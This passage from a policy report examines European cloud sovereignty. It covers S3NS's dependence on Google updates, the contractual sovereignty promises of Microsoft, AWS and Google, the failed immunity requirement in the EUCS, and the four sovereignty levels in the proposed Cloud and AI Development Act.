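The disagreement is partly about what counts as surviving a halt in updates. Thales can keep machines running for a year, and a system does not stop working because it has missed an update. Limantour also argued that an attack on a cloud usually needs ten to twenty small steps, so the operator can block it at one step without fixing the original flaw. This helps for a while, but each unfixed flaw gives attackers another possible step. Lucas sells a competing service, but his objection is sound. A year without fixes would be safe only if S3NS could write the important ones itself, and it has not shown publicly that it can.

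To settle part of the question, S3NS could stop accepting Google's updates on a test copy of its cloud for several months, while its own engineers fixed any flaws found and outside experts tried to break in. Chatelain asked Strubel whether ANSSI tests for missing updates and how long a service could run without them. Strubel did not describe such a test or give a duration. Lucas suspected that nobody had carried the exercise through to the end.

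Even if Thales keeps its promise, a year may be too short for customers to leave. The government gives state bodies up to 18 months to move once an acceptable service becomes available, and the health data platform took far longer to move off Azure. During that time ANSSI could colour the service orange or red to steer customers away while leaving its qualification in place, so the service would still be legally compliant.

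### What operating autonomy guarantees

SecNumCloud requires only limited protection against a supplier's withdrawal. Under ANSSI's definition, an operator without the skills to keep the service running may rely on at least two other companies. Chatelain describes operating autonomy more strictly, as the ability to continue with no outside help. The difference hardly matters for Google's own code, because there are unlikely to be two other companies that could maintain it.

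S3NS meets this requirement, since ANSSI qualified it. But the definition covers supplying the service and does not require the operator to be able to replace every update. Chatelain concluded that the qualification does not protect against losing updates to the cloud's underlying software, and considered this a particular problem for hybrid services such as S3NS. Thales's 12-month promise therefore goes beyond the standard's wording. As Google reported it, though, the promise does not specify how secure the service would be during that year or what customers could claim if Thales broke it.

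### The dispute over hybrid clouds

S3NS's qualification in December 2025 started a dispute over whether a cloud built on Google's technology deserves the same label as one built by a European company. Critics say the hybrid model remains dependent on American technology despite its French label. Philippe Miltin, head of Outscale, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the debate had since moved towards technological dependence and the ability to survive a break in supply.

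Lucas objected to including hybrids in any pass-or-fail label. He feared that Europe would lower its requirements to admit them, just to have enough suppliers. He preferred separate scores showing customers how a service performs on each kind of dependence. Miltin was more worried about prices than about a cut-off. He cited the American company Broadcom's purchase of VMware, whose software many clouds use to divide one machine among several customers. Having a French operator does not remove this pressure on prices, because the operator still has to pay its American supplier for the technology.

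Strubel called the term "hybrid" misleading, because every qualified cloud contains foreign technology and no company masters all the components. One of OVHcloud's qualified services in the catalogue, for example, runs on VMware. In his view, who operates the cloud matters more than where each component comes from. He contrasted cloud computing, where the operator can run the foreign technology itself, with 5G, where the equipment supplier has to work directly on the network. Because a European 5G operator cannot keep that supplier off its network, ANSSI's analysis leads it to exclude some suppliers altogether.

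Strubel also defended the qualification's narrow role. It covers defined risks, above all foreign access to data and a foreign order to switch off the service, and ANSSI does not adjust its security judgments to favour French products. He compared this to aviation, where some officials check the safety of both Airbus and Boeing aircraft while others promote Airbus. French engineers are also learning from S3NS how a large American cloud works, which he saw as a benefit ANSSI had not intended.

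Google went further and presented S3NS as a new competitor to the hyperscalers. Geraud de Lescazes also pointed to France's nuclear industry, which had developed its own reactor technology before the electricity company EDF chose to buy licences from the American company Westinghouse. The comparison shows that a country can build expertise on foreign technology, but it is weak evidence of how S3NS would cope without Google, because a reactor design does not need thousands of new components a day.

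Strubel is right that S3NS's competitors also use foreign components, but the degree of dependence differs. Scaleway says it develops its own software, uses open-source code and needs no licence from companies such as Google, Microsoft or Broadcom. If American deliveries stopped, it could keep repairing its own programs, whereas S3NS would depend on code that Google's engineers wrote and know best. A yes-or-no qualification works for deciding whether a foreign court can command the operator, but it does not show how long each service could last. Strubel accepted that scores for technological dependence would be a useful addition to the qualification, as long as they did not replace it.

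A wider embargo would affect every French provider. Lucas acknowledged that Europe has few server makers, so a ban on hardware would eventually affect Scaleway too. Customers would also lose updates for the American software on their own computers. Strubel stated under oath on 30 April 2026 that nobody has a solution to a general loss of access to American or Chinese technology, and that without updates Europe's situation would quickly become untenable. Chatelain recommended that a committee of economists estimate how much a general American cut-off would cost France and Europe, sector by sector.

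## What did Microsoft, Amazon and Google promise Europe in 2025, and who can enforce it?

In 2025 Microsoft, Amazon and Google promised European customers more protection from foreign orders, mostly on clouds the companies still own and run. Some of these promises are in contracts, so customers can enforce them. But none of the companies promised to disobey a US order that the courts have upheld, and some contract terms expressly allow the company to comply.

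Microsoft promised to go to court to fight a cut-off of cloud services, Amazon built a separate cloud in Germany, and Google offered three levels of separation from its ordinary cloud.

### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Microsoft announced five "digital commitments" to Europe on 30 April 2025. Much of the announcement concerned investment and security, such as a plan to increase its European data centre capacity by 40 percent in two years. Three promises dealt with the risk of a cut-off:

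- Board: directors who are all European nationals would oversee Microsoft's European data centres.
- Court challenge: Microsoft would contest any government order to suspend its cloud in Europe.
- Fallback: if a court ever required Microsoft to stop, European partners would keep services going, with the right to use backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland.

In September 2025 Microsoft made the court challenge a contractual duty in Appendix D of its Data Protection Addendum, the standard data terms for its products. Microsoft says the duty binds the American parent company as well as its subsidiaries. This makes it stronger than a promise from an Irish subsidiary alone, because the US government could send its order to the parent.

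Microsoft owes this duty to the European Commission and to national, federal and regional governments in the EU, the countries preparing to join it, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and a few smaller states. Its list does not include companies, municipal governments or international organisations, so the duty does not appear to cover the International Criminal Court, whose officials are already under US sanctions.

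Microsoft can also revise the addendum. Under the February 2025 edition, the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription stay fixed until it ends (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could therefore weaken the duty, but the change would apply to a government only from its next renewal.

Microsoft was already contractually required to challenge government demands for the data of public bodies and companies in the EU wherever it had a legal basis to do so. In a later overview, Microsoft promises to compensate its customers' users, such as citizens whose records a ministry holds, if it discloses their data in breach of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

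### The sovereign products of June 2025

Microsoft announced Microsoft Sovereign Cloud on 16 June, six days after two of its managers testified to the French Senate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Promises to Keep European Cloud Data in Europe* (2025) lists its three parts. Sovereign Public Cloud runs in Microsoft's ordinary European data centres, Sovereign Private Cloud runs on dedicated equipment the customer can control, and the National Partner Clouds are local operators such as Bleu.

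Sovereign Public Cloud offers the least separation. ITPro's *What the new Microsoft Sovereign Cloud push means for European customers* quotes Microsoft's promise that data would stay in Europe "under European Law", but US law also applies.

Under the main new feature, Data Guardian, staff in Europe must approve any request by a Microsoft engineer elsewhere for remote access to a system in Europe and record it in a tamper-proof log, according to heise online's *Sovereign by customer request*. This should stop an engineer in the United States from secretly copying a file. But the approving staff also work for Microsoft, so Data Guardian does not prevent the company from carrying out an order it has decided to obey.

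Sovereign Private Cloud protects better against a cut-off because a customer can run Microsoft's email and document-sharing software on its own machines, without any connection to Microsoft. The customer then has to maintain those machines, and would still lose updates after an export ban.

### Amazon's separate cloud in Germany

AWS announced its European Sovereign Cloud in October 2023 (AWS, 2023). Mobile Europe reports that in May 2024 AWS said it would invest €7.8 billion in the project up to 2040. That averages less than €500 million a year. AWS set out the governance in June 2025 and opened the cloud on 15 January 2026 (AWS, 2026). The data centres are in the German state of Brandenburg.

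The new cloud has its own infrastructure, billing and identity systems, so customers need a separate account. AWS's *Design approach* describes two remaining links with the rest of the company. AWS's global teams continue to develop the software, and some operational data, such as internal system metrics, can leave the EU. Customers' files should stay in the EU, along with the names, labels and permissions customers attach to them.

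Four German companies operate the cloud, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One employs the staff, another owns the infrastructure, and a third holds the digital certificates that prove a server is genuine. The fourth, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, owns the other three. Customers in the EU contract with AWS's company in Luxembourg, not with any of these four.

The German parent has two managing directors and a five-member advisory board, all EU citizens living in the EU. Three of the board members are Amazon executives, although AWS calls the board independent. The other two are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive. The board mainly advises the managing directors on matters such as access controls.

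### What Amazon's contract says

AWS (2025) put its main promises in an addendum dated 5 December 2025, which applies automatically to every customer of the new cloud:

- Location: AWS will not move customers' content out of the EU unless the customer asks or a binding government order requires it. The exception is not limited to European governments.
- Requests for data: AWS must try to redirect the authority to the customer, notify the customer if the law allows, and challenge requests that conflict with EU law. If it still has to comply, it must disclose as little as possible.
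- Staff: only people working in the EU for an EU-registered AWS company may operate the cloud, and they must be EU residents or citizens.
- Governance: AWS must give 12 months' notice before a material change to the German parent's articles. It can skip the notice if the law requires the change or if the advisory board unanimously agrees that the change would not harm customers' protections.
- Closure: AWS must give 12 months' notice before closing the cloud, or as much as is practicable if the law forces it to close.

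The unanimity rule gives the two outsiders some real power, since either can stop AWS from using that exception.

AWS also says the cloud is designed to run indefinitely without a connection to infrastructure outside the EU. This covers a cut cable or a lost link to American systems, but not a US order forbidding AWS to serve a customer. AWS has a contractual duty to challenge some requests for data, but the addendum does not include a duty like Microsoft's to contest a suspension.

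### Google's three levels

Google Cloud (2025) divides its sovereign offers into three products, which differ mainly in who runs the machines:

- Data Boundary: Google runs its ordinary public cloud, with limits on where data is stored and who can see it. Customers can keep their encryption keys outside Google's systems and refuse requests to use them.
- Dedicated: a local partner runs Google's software on separate infrastructure, as S3NS does in France.
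- Air-Gapped: the cloud has no connection to Google or the internet. Google, the customer or a partner can operate it, according to ITPro's *Google is getting serious on cloud sovereignty*.

Google made its legal promises later, after S3NS qualified in December 2025. In *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, Google executives Gupta and Haridas wrote that the company would use all available legal avenues against an order to suspend its cloud in any country. If Google could no longer operate the cloud but someone else could, it would arrange for a qualified third party to take over. Local companies could also use Google's code to offer its services in their own territory. Gupta and Haridas did not mention a contract that contains these promises.

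They also said Dedicated is designed to run for "up to 12 months" after losing its connection to Google, which is weaker than a promise that it will run for a full year.

### Which promises a customer can enforce

The table compares the main promises. "None named" means that the company's published account does not identify a contract, checker or remedy.

| Promise | Who owes it to whom | Contract | Who checks | After a breach |
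|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft will "promptly and vigorously contest" a suspension order | Microsoft Corporation and its subsidiaries, to the listed governments and the Commission | Yes, Appendix D | The customer, who can see whether Microsoft goes to court | Contract claim if Microsoft fails to contest the order |
| Microsoft will have "a European board of directors" over its data centres | Microsoft, to the public | None named | An independent auditor, not yet named | None named |
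| Microsoft will keep "back-up copies of our code" in Switzerland | Microsoft, to its European partners | Partner agreements, not public | The same promised auditor | Depends on the agreements |
| Microsoft will "challenge any government demand" for customers' data if it has legal grounds | Microsoft, to public bodies and companies in the EU | Yes | Often only Microsoft, if the demand is secret | Compensation for customers' users if disclosure violates the GDPR |
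| Microsoft's public cloud will have "operations and access controlled by European personnel", as quoted by ITPro | Microsoft, to customers in its European regions | None named for Data Guardian | Microsoft's access log | None named |
| AWS "will not move or copy Your Content" outside the EU | AWS's Luxembourg company, to EU customers of the new cloud | Yes, except for government orders | Auditors hired by AWS | Contract claim |
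| AWS will let only its "European Sovereign Cloud Staff" operate the service | The same | Yes | Auditors hired by AWS | Contract claim |
| AWS has a cloud "designed to operate independently and indefinitely" | The same | Yes, for a lost connection | Auditors hired by AWS | Contract claim |
| AWS will give EU-resident staff access to "a replica of the source code" | AWS, to the public | Not in the addendum | None named | None named |
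| Google will "seek to limit, modify, or object to" a suspension order, according to Gupta and Haridas | Google, to the public | None named | None named | None named |
| Google "cannot remotely access or shut down" Air-Gapped, according to Gupta and Haridas | Google, to customers | None named | The customer, who can inspect the connections | None named |

A contract claim helps only if the customer learns about the breach. Microsoft explains that US law forbids providers from confirming or denying specific demands covered by a secrecy obligation. A ministry might therefore never find out whether Microsoft challenged a demand for the ministry's files.

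AWS chooses and pays its auditors, and customers can get a copy of the yearly report only under a non-disclosure agreement. Customers who want their own audit of how AWS handles personal data must first instruct AWS to carry out its existing audit. They can ask for a different arrangement, but if AWS refuses, their stated remedy is to end the contract.

A SecNumCloud provider needs ANSSI's approval for its evaluator and can lose its qualification, whereas a breach of AWS's or Microsoft's contract leads at most to claims from individual customers. AWS's addendum sets no fixed penalty, and any limits on liability in its main customer agreement still apply.

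### Why European directors do not make a cloud independent

Amazon.com owns all of the European Sovereign Cloud (InfoQ, 2026). Under German law, the owners of a GmbH, a private limited company, can instruct its managing directors and can normally dismiss them at any time. The articles of association can restrict this, but a sole owner can change them.

Suppose a US judge orders Amazon to produce a file from Brandenburg, and the directors of the German companies believe that handing it over would break the GDPR. They must refuse an unlawful instruction. Amazon could then ask the judge to narrow or drop the order because US and EU law conflict. The German companies strengthen that argument, but Amazon remains within the court's jurisdiction and could be penalized for not complying.

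The directors are also close to the parent company. Stefan Hoechbauer heads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe, and Stéphane Israël leads its wider work on digital sovereignty. Microsoft's European board has a similar weakness, because its members work for Microsoft's Irish subsidiary.

Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough* compares the German group to an independent company that buys from AWS and manages its own finances, but accepts that Amazon ultimately owns it. That independence could matter in court, since Heuking (2026), a German law firm, says the reach of the CLOUD Act depends largely on corporate structure, contractual rights and actual influence over data processing. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) warns that some investigators may interpret "possession, custody or control" aggressively unless the phrase is defined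 more clearly.

Amazon could therefore contest an order, but it would probably fail because of its full ownership. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne came to a similar conclusion about the reach of US authorities in an opinion for the German interior ministry, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*.

In China, Amazon has accepted two local companies, Sinnet and NWCD, as operators of AWS's regions. AWS's decision to run its European cloud itself is therefore a business choice, and a stricter legal condition might change it.

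### If the court challenge fails

Microsoft's duty to contest a suspension is the strongest promise against a cut-off, because it binds the parent company and is part of government contracts. But if the US Commerce Department forbade Microsoft to serve the French state and Microsoft sued, it would still need a judge to pause the order, because a lawsuit does not normally suspend one. Without a pause, the service would have to stop at once, as Anthropic's models did in June 2026, and stay off while the case continued.

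If the courts upheld the order, Microsoft would have kept its promise, and the customer would have no claim for breach of it. The customer would then depend on the fallback. In April 2025 Microsoft described the fallback as a response to a court order to suspend services, which left it unclear whether an order from a government department would also count. Its later overview covers any case in which a non-European government legally prevents Microsoft from serving a customer. Public bodies and highly regulated companies could then move to a European-run environment, which Microsoft is to set up with Delos.

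Such a move would be difficult in an emergency. The operator would need enough servers and trained staff. Microsoft has more than 200 data centres in Europe, while Bleu and Delos were set up for a limited group of national customers. The customer would also need its data, and a ministry without its own backup might have to retrieve its files from a service that Microsoft was no longer allowed to provide.

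The Swiss copies of the code would solve only part of the problem. Microsoft said where it would store them but not who would control the repository. If Microsoft controlled it, a US order could forbid the company to release the code. An independent custodian would be safer, but the partners would still face the same maintenance and export-control problems that S3NS would face without Google.

An AWS customer would have less contractual protection. AWS would have to give the customer as much notice of a forced closure as practicable, but the addendum does not promise a fallback operator. The staff in Brandenburg might have the source code and the skills to continue, but they work for Amazon. The directors could more easily refuse to hand over data when doing so would be illegal than refuse to stop serving a customer.

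Google's Air-Gapped product gives the best protection against a sudden loss of service, if the customer or a European partner operates it. Google could not switch it off from the United States, whatever a court decided, but the software would become outdated without updates.

### What the companies had delivered by December 2026

Microsoft's European board took office on 26 June 2025, less than two months after the announcement, and the duty to contest suspensions followed in September. Microsoft and Delos signed their fallback agreement in November 2025, but in its overview from that year Microsoft still writes that the companies "will establish" the partnership and that it "will engage" the independent auditor it had promised in April.

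Microsoft has since weakened another part of the same addendum. On 22 May 2026 it cut the notice it gives before letting a new AI subcontractor handle customer data to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). The previous minimum for most new subcontractors was six months. The change does not affect the promise on suspensions, but it shows that Microsoft can weaken the contract's protections for customers in future subscriptions.

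AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud two weeks after its end-of-2025 target. In June 2025 it had promised the "same service portfolio" as its ordinary cloud, which then had more than 240 services. The new cloud opened with more than 90, according to Futurum's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure*. AWS did improve on its original plan for the advisory board, which called for four members, only one of them an outsider.

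Other parts were unfinished in July 2026. AWS was still moving towards staffing the cloud only with EU citizens, which is more than its contract requires. An outside auditor was still checking the cloud against AWS's own list of sovereignty controls. Smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal were still only planned.

Google opened a centre in Munich in November 2025 where customers can work with its sovereign products. S3NS's qualification in December gave Dedicated an outside check that Microsoft's and Amazon's own European clouds lack. By November 2026, Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* listed Gemini, Google's AI model, among the services customers can run on their own premises, including in the air-gapped version.

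### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics accuse the companies of using the word "sovereign" for services that remain under US law. Harald Wehnes, a professor at the University of Würzburg, called Amazon's announcement "sovereignty washing", according to Newswav's *Amazon expands EU sovereign cloud to counter US data laws*. Wehnes argued that customers could avoid exposure to US law by choosing a European provider such as IONOS or Hetzner.

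Wehnes is right about Amazon's cloud but too confident about the alternatives. AWS points out that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations in the United States, and Hetzner rents out servers there. Hetzner is still less exposed to the Act than Amazon because it is a German company.

Independent analysts were also sceptical of Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2025) left open whether the April commitments were "more theatre or reality", and noted that Microsoft knows how difficult and expensive it is for customers to leave its cloud. Microsoft had offered to make its software available on European companies' clouds. Forrester judged in *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe* that this would help competition between cloud providers but would not make Europe less dependent on Microsoft.

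The companies reply that most customers do not need full separation. Microsoft believes its public cloud can meet most customers' sovereignty requirements, and Google says its range of services reflects different needs and levels of risk. AWS's argument relies more on its technology. A spokesperson told The Register, in *AWS parades orgs that took up its offer for Euro Sovereign Cloud*, that not even AWS employees can access customer data. AWS's FAQ makes the narrower claim that "many" of its core services are designed to prevent such access.

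For ordinary business data, the companies have a good case. The CNIL also considered the risk of foreign disclosure generally limited for non-sensitive data. Local staff, access logs and customer-held keys reduce other risks, such as misuse by an employee abroad. But Microsoft's claim that its public cloud is "a sovereign cloud by design" goes too far, because a buyer could take it to mean protection from US orders. Microsoft itself recommends Bleu and Delos for customers with stricter national requirements.

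## Why has France's condition not become a rule for the whole European Union?

France has not persuaded enough other governments. It wanted the EUCS, the EU's planned cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, to exclude providers under non-European control from its highest level. Drafts included such a rule until March 2024, when it was removed, and the Commission had not adopted the scheme by June 2026.

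The Commission reopened the question that month by proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Public bodies in every member state would have to buy clouds that meet one of four levels of sovereignty, and the top two levels would generally exclude American-controlled providers. But each government would decide which activities need those levels. The European Parliament was still working on the proposal in November 2026, so it is not yet binding.

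### How the EUCS lost its immunity requirement

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 allows the Commission to create certificates that are valid in every member state. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafts a scheme, national authorities comment on it, and the Commission adopts it after a vote by representatives of the member states.

The EUCS would be voluntary, but the NIS2 directive lets governments require important companies to use certified products. The certificate could therefore become a condition for selling to much of the European market. France also had its own scheme, SecNumCloud, to protect. National schemes lose their effect once an EU scheme covers the same services, so an EUCS without an immunity requirement might replace SecNumCloud with a weaker scheme.

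The drafts changed several times:

- December 2020: ENISA published a first draft without a rule on foreign ownership.
- 2022: a new draft added an immunity requirement at the highest level, along the lines of SecNumCloud.
- May 2023: a further draft reserved the top level for providers with their head office in the EU and no effective control from outside it. A hyperscaler could take part only as a minority partner in a joint venture, much as Google does in S3NS.
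- March 2024: the rule disappeared. Providers would only have to disclose where they keep data and which countries' laws apply to them.

Italy and Spain supported France, while the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden led the opposition. Germany asked in 2022 for a political discussion instead of a decision among technical experts. Industry was also divided. In April 2024, 18 European companies, including Airbus, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, urged governments to reject the new draft. Two months later, 26 industry groups, including several American chambers of commerce in Europe, asked for a scheme that did not discriminate against foreign providers.

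In July 2024 the CNIL objected that the EUCS no longer included the immunity criteria, even as an option. It wanted them restored as an option for only the most sensitive personal data. Without them, it argued, public bodies and companies could not rely on the EUCS when choosing a cloud for such data, and European providers would get no help in winning public contracts. The CNIL pointed out that the dominant American firms had benefited at home from FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services. That comparison is imperfect because FedRAMP sets security requirements but has no general cap on foreign ownership.

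The choice of a technical certificate as the instrument worked against France, because opponents could argue that it was the wrong place to decide which countries' companies may serve European governments. The European Commission now takes a similar view. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of CADA, describes certification under the Cybersecurity Act as unsuited to sovereignty concerns that go beyond technical security. The Commission announced that work on the EUCS would resume, five and a half years after the first draft, but as a purely technical scheme that CADA could build on.

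### How the Commission scores its own suppliers

While the EUCS was stalled, the Commission wrote sovereignty criteria for its own purchases. It published the Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a tender worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework applies to that tender, and other public buyers can choose whether to adopt it.

The Commission rates each offer against eight objectives, on a scale from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full control from within the EU). It then combines the results into a weighted score:

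| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, such as ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Exposure to foreign law | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

An offer that got no points for legal exposure and full marks on everything else would score 90 percent. This supports the objection to scoring that Strubel, the head of ANSSI, raised before the Assemblée nationale inquiry.

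The framework partly addresses Strubel's objection, because for each tender the buyer also sets a minimum level for every objective and rejects offers below it. A high minimum for the legal exposure objective would work much like SecNumCloud's ownership rule, but a low one would leave the objection unanswered.

### What the revised Cybersecurity Act would add

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, often called CSA2. It would create a procedure for non-technical risks in the supply chain, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier. The EU could then restrict suppliers from countries of concern in critical sectors.

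Two days later the European Parliament adopted a resolution on technological sovereignty. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) describes it as a strong call to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign digital infrastructure. The resolution does not bind the Commission, but it suggests Parliament would support going further than the 2024 draft of the EUCS.

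Strubel welcomed the revision because it reopened the European debate on non-technical risks. He argued that Europe needs a general legal framework because it cannot examine every technology case by case. But the Commission did not use the revision to restore the immunity requirement for cloud services. It put the cloud rules into CADA and left the wider supply chain to CSA2, which was still a proposal in June 2026.

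### The four levels in CADA

The Commission presented CADA on 3 June 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have equal say and must agree on the text, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Inside Global Tech's legal analysis *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes the sovereignty rules as likely to be one of the main points of dispute between the two.

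The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Provider under foreign control | Foreign software | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Self-assessment, which a national authority reviews unless the provider is a small or medium-sized company |
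| 2 | Allowed if it shows safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Allowed with controls on remote features, code audits and a migration plan | Independent audit and national authority |
| 3 | Barred unless the Commission has recognised its home country | As at level 2 | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Barred | Barred if a foreign company controls its development | As at level 2 |

A hyperscaler's European subsidiary could reach level 1 by keeping its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU and meeting current security standards. Whether it could reach level 2 is harder to predict. A provider under American control would have to show that it has taken the measures needed to prevent foreign access to data, and would have to prevent its parent from making it apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise.

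On a strict reading, no subsidiary wholly owned by a US company could promise this, because the parent must obey US orders. A more lenient auditor might accept a separate corporate structure, European staff and a cloud that can run on its own, which is what AWS offers in Germany. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, concludes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that level 2 leaves room for sovereign cloud arrangements with US hyperscalers.

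Level 3 comes closest to SecNumCloud. Its criteria exclude any provider that a foreign country or company controls, but set no percentage caps. S3NS would probably pass this test, since Google owns only 5 percent and has no vote. Google's role as a software supplier should not be an obstacle either, because the subcontractor rules at this level apply only to companies that may need access to classified or sensitive information, and Google must have no such access. However, S3NS would have to employ only EU citizens on the service, which SecNumCloud does not require.

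S3NS and Bleu would almost certainly fail level 4, because Google and Microsoft decide how the two providers' software is developed and which of its security flaws to fix first. Fully European providers might also struggle, because American companies lead the development of much widely used open-source software and level 4 does not clearly exempt it. The criteria do not cover hardware at any level, so a provider could reach level 4 with American processors.

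CADA would go further than SecNumCloud in its treatment of subsidiaries outside the EU. From level 2 upwards, a provider would have to separate any such subsidiary from the European parent legally, technically and organisationally. This would address the weakness that the Canadian order against OVHcloud exposed, although a foreign judge might still not accept the separation.

At the same levels, providers may not let AI systems operated from outside the EU learn from data that customers generate by using the service. Irion and Warso note that the ban does not clearly cover all the data customers store in the service, or the provider's own use of that data for training within the EU.

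### Who would choose the level and check it

Each member state would have a year after the act enters into force to list the public activities that help preserve public order. These could be in sectors such as energy and health, or in areas such as defence, justice and policing. The member state would then assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to use at least a level 1 cloud.

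A government that wanted to keep buying from American companies could therefore choose level 2 for most of its sensitive activities. The Commission could overrule that choice if level 2 did not adequately protect public order. France could choose level 3 or 4, but it could not make the Netherlands do the same.

A public body that has to change provider would get at most 12 months to move. It could avoid the rules if no suitable recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable offers, or if the cost would be disproportionate. These exceptions resemble the French derogations, and a ministry that wanted to keep its American software would probably rely on the cost exception.

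CADA's system of checks differs more from the French one. Under SecNumCloud, ANSSI evaluates every applicant through evaluators it has approved. Under CADA, a provider seeking level 2 or higher would hire its own auditor. The auditor could not take a fee that depends on the result or have audited the provider under the act in the previous ten years. An auditor would then review the result every year.

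Under CADA, the authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment would decide on recognition. For several large American companies, that country is likely to be Ireland, which opposed the immunity requirement in the EUCS. ANSSI could object to a draft decision within 60 days, but if the Irish authority insisted, the Commission would make the final decision. CADA would also add fines and a right to compensation for customers, which SecNumCloud does not provide.

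The act could also limit what France may demand. Irion and Warso warn that it might set a maximum for sovereignty requirements instead of a minimum. They estimate that about 70 percent of public sector activities would stay at level 1 because those activities do not contribute to public order. French law also protects state data when a breach could damage intellectual property. Some of that data may not meet the public order test, and France might then be unable to require a stricter cloud for it.

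Parliament may widen the act. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry grow. Parliament's draft report would also extend mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services, judging by Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. The Commission's version only allows these companies to assess their own risks, although the Commission could later require some of them to do so.

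CADA's new rules would not apply until one year after it enters into force. If that happened at the end of 2027, governments would have to finish their first assessments by the end of 2028, and some public bodies could stay with their current provider until late 2029.

### How Germany's approach differs

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, shares ANSSI's concerns but prefers a different method. On 17 November 2025 the two agencies published a joint statement on criteria for cloud sovereignty. According to ANSSI (2025), they agreed that dependence on non-European technology creates risks for confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure. They also agreed to promote strong standards at national and European level. The statement did not commit Germany to SecNumCloud's ownership caps.

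The BSI has since set out its own criteria for cloud autonomy, called C3A. They describe several degrees of control, so a customer can choose how much it needs. They complement the older C5 catalogue, under which a private auditor reports on a provider's security and the BSI issues no certificate.

Strubel called the differences with Germany slight, but he expected the European debate to be as much about how to verify the criteria as about the criteria themselves, because Germany had not chosen a certification as demanding as SecNumCloud. If two schemes both require that foreign companies have no access to data, a customer can rely more on the one in which a state agency has examined the systems.

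CADA combines the two approaches. It has several levels, like C3A, and its upper levels make foreign control a pass-or-fail criterion, as SecNumCloud does. Its audits are closer to German practice.

### The case against excluding foreign providers

Opponents' main objections are that the rules discriminate, raise costs, weaken security and invite retaliation. ECIPE, a free-trade think tank in Brussels, raised all four against the EUCS drafts in 2023. On the day CADA appeared, CCIA, an American industry association whose members include Amazon and Google, also objected that it was discriminatory (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

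Opponents have a serious argument that such a rule would be discriminatory. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement forbids governments that have opened a market from treating a locally established supplier worse because it is foreign-owned. A rule that rejects a company with an American parent, however secure its service, does that. Europe would have to rely on an exception, such as those for national security and for measures necessary to protect public order.

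This may explain why the Commission used public order as the threshold for CADA's higher levels. Irion and Warso want to remove that threshold or define it broadly. Their change would protect more data but make the exception harder to defend, because Europe would have to show why public order depends on protecting data such as a town's library records.

The word "necessary" would be the main difficulty in court. The United States could argue that encryption protects data without excluding anyone. Europe could reply that encryption does not protect data during processing or prevent a cut-off of service. This reply is convincing for medical records or police files, but much less so for routine correspondence. CADA also requires public buyers to give credit for European technology when they purchase innovative cloud and AI services. Although this credit must not decide the contract, it looks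 more like industrial policy than a security measure.

No WTO panel is known to have ruled on an ownership rule for cloud services. A ruling might have little effect anyway, because the losing government can block it by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked the judges to hear appeals since 2019.

The cost objection is partly right. Strubel acknowledged that European suppliers rarely match foreign ones on both price and performance, and called the difference an investment. The Commission has not shown convincingly how large that investment would be. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body that checks the evidence behind new laws, rejected the analysis for CADA twice. The second rejection, in its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), followed a resubmission on 30 April, and the Commission still published the proposal five weeks later. The Board's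 negative opinions concern the quality of the analysis and do not prove that the policy would cost too much.

The claim about weaker security is less persuasive, because SecNumCloud has hundreds of technical requirements alongside its ownership rules, and S3NS shows that a European operator can use a hyperscaler's software. Still, the hyperscalers spend more on security than any European rival, and a public body that had to leave them for a poorly run local cloud would be worse off.

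Strubel added that relying on one dominant product is a risk. He said France suffered less than other countries from the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 partly because fewer French organisations used that company's software. The example supports having several suppliers, but it does not show that they must be European.

### Where European industry stands

European companies broadly support CADA but disagree about how far it should go. Most critics come from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

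Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, asked legislators to preserve the integrity of the assurance levels. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecoms operators, welcomed common criteria and the use of public demand to support European providers, but wanted the requirements to be "ambitious but proportionate". It was also cautious about binding private operators of critical services. Telecoms companies would gain customers from CADA as cloud providers, but they also operate critical services, so extending the act to such operators could restrict which clouds they may use.

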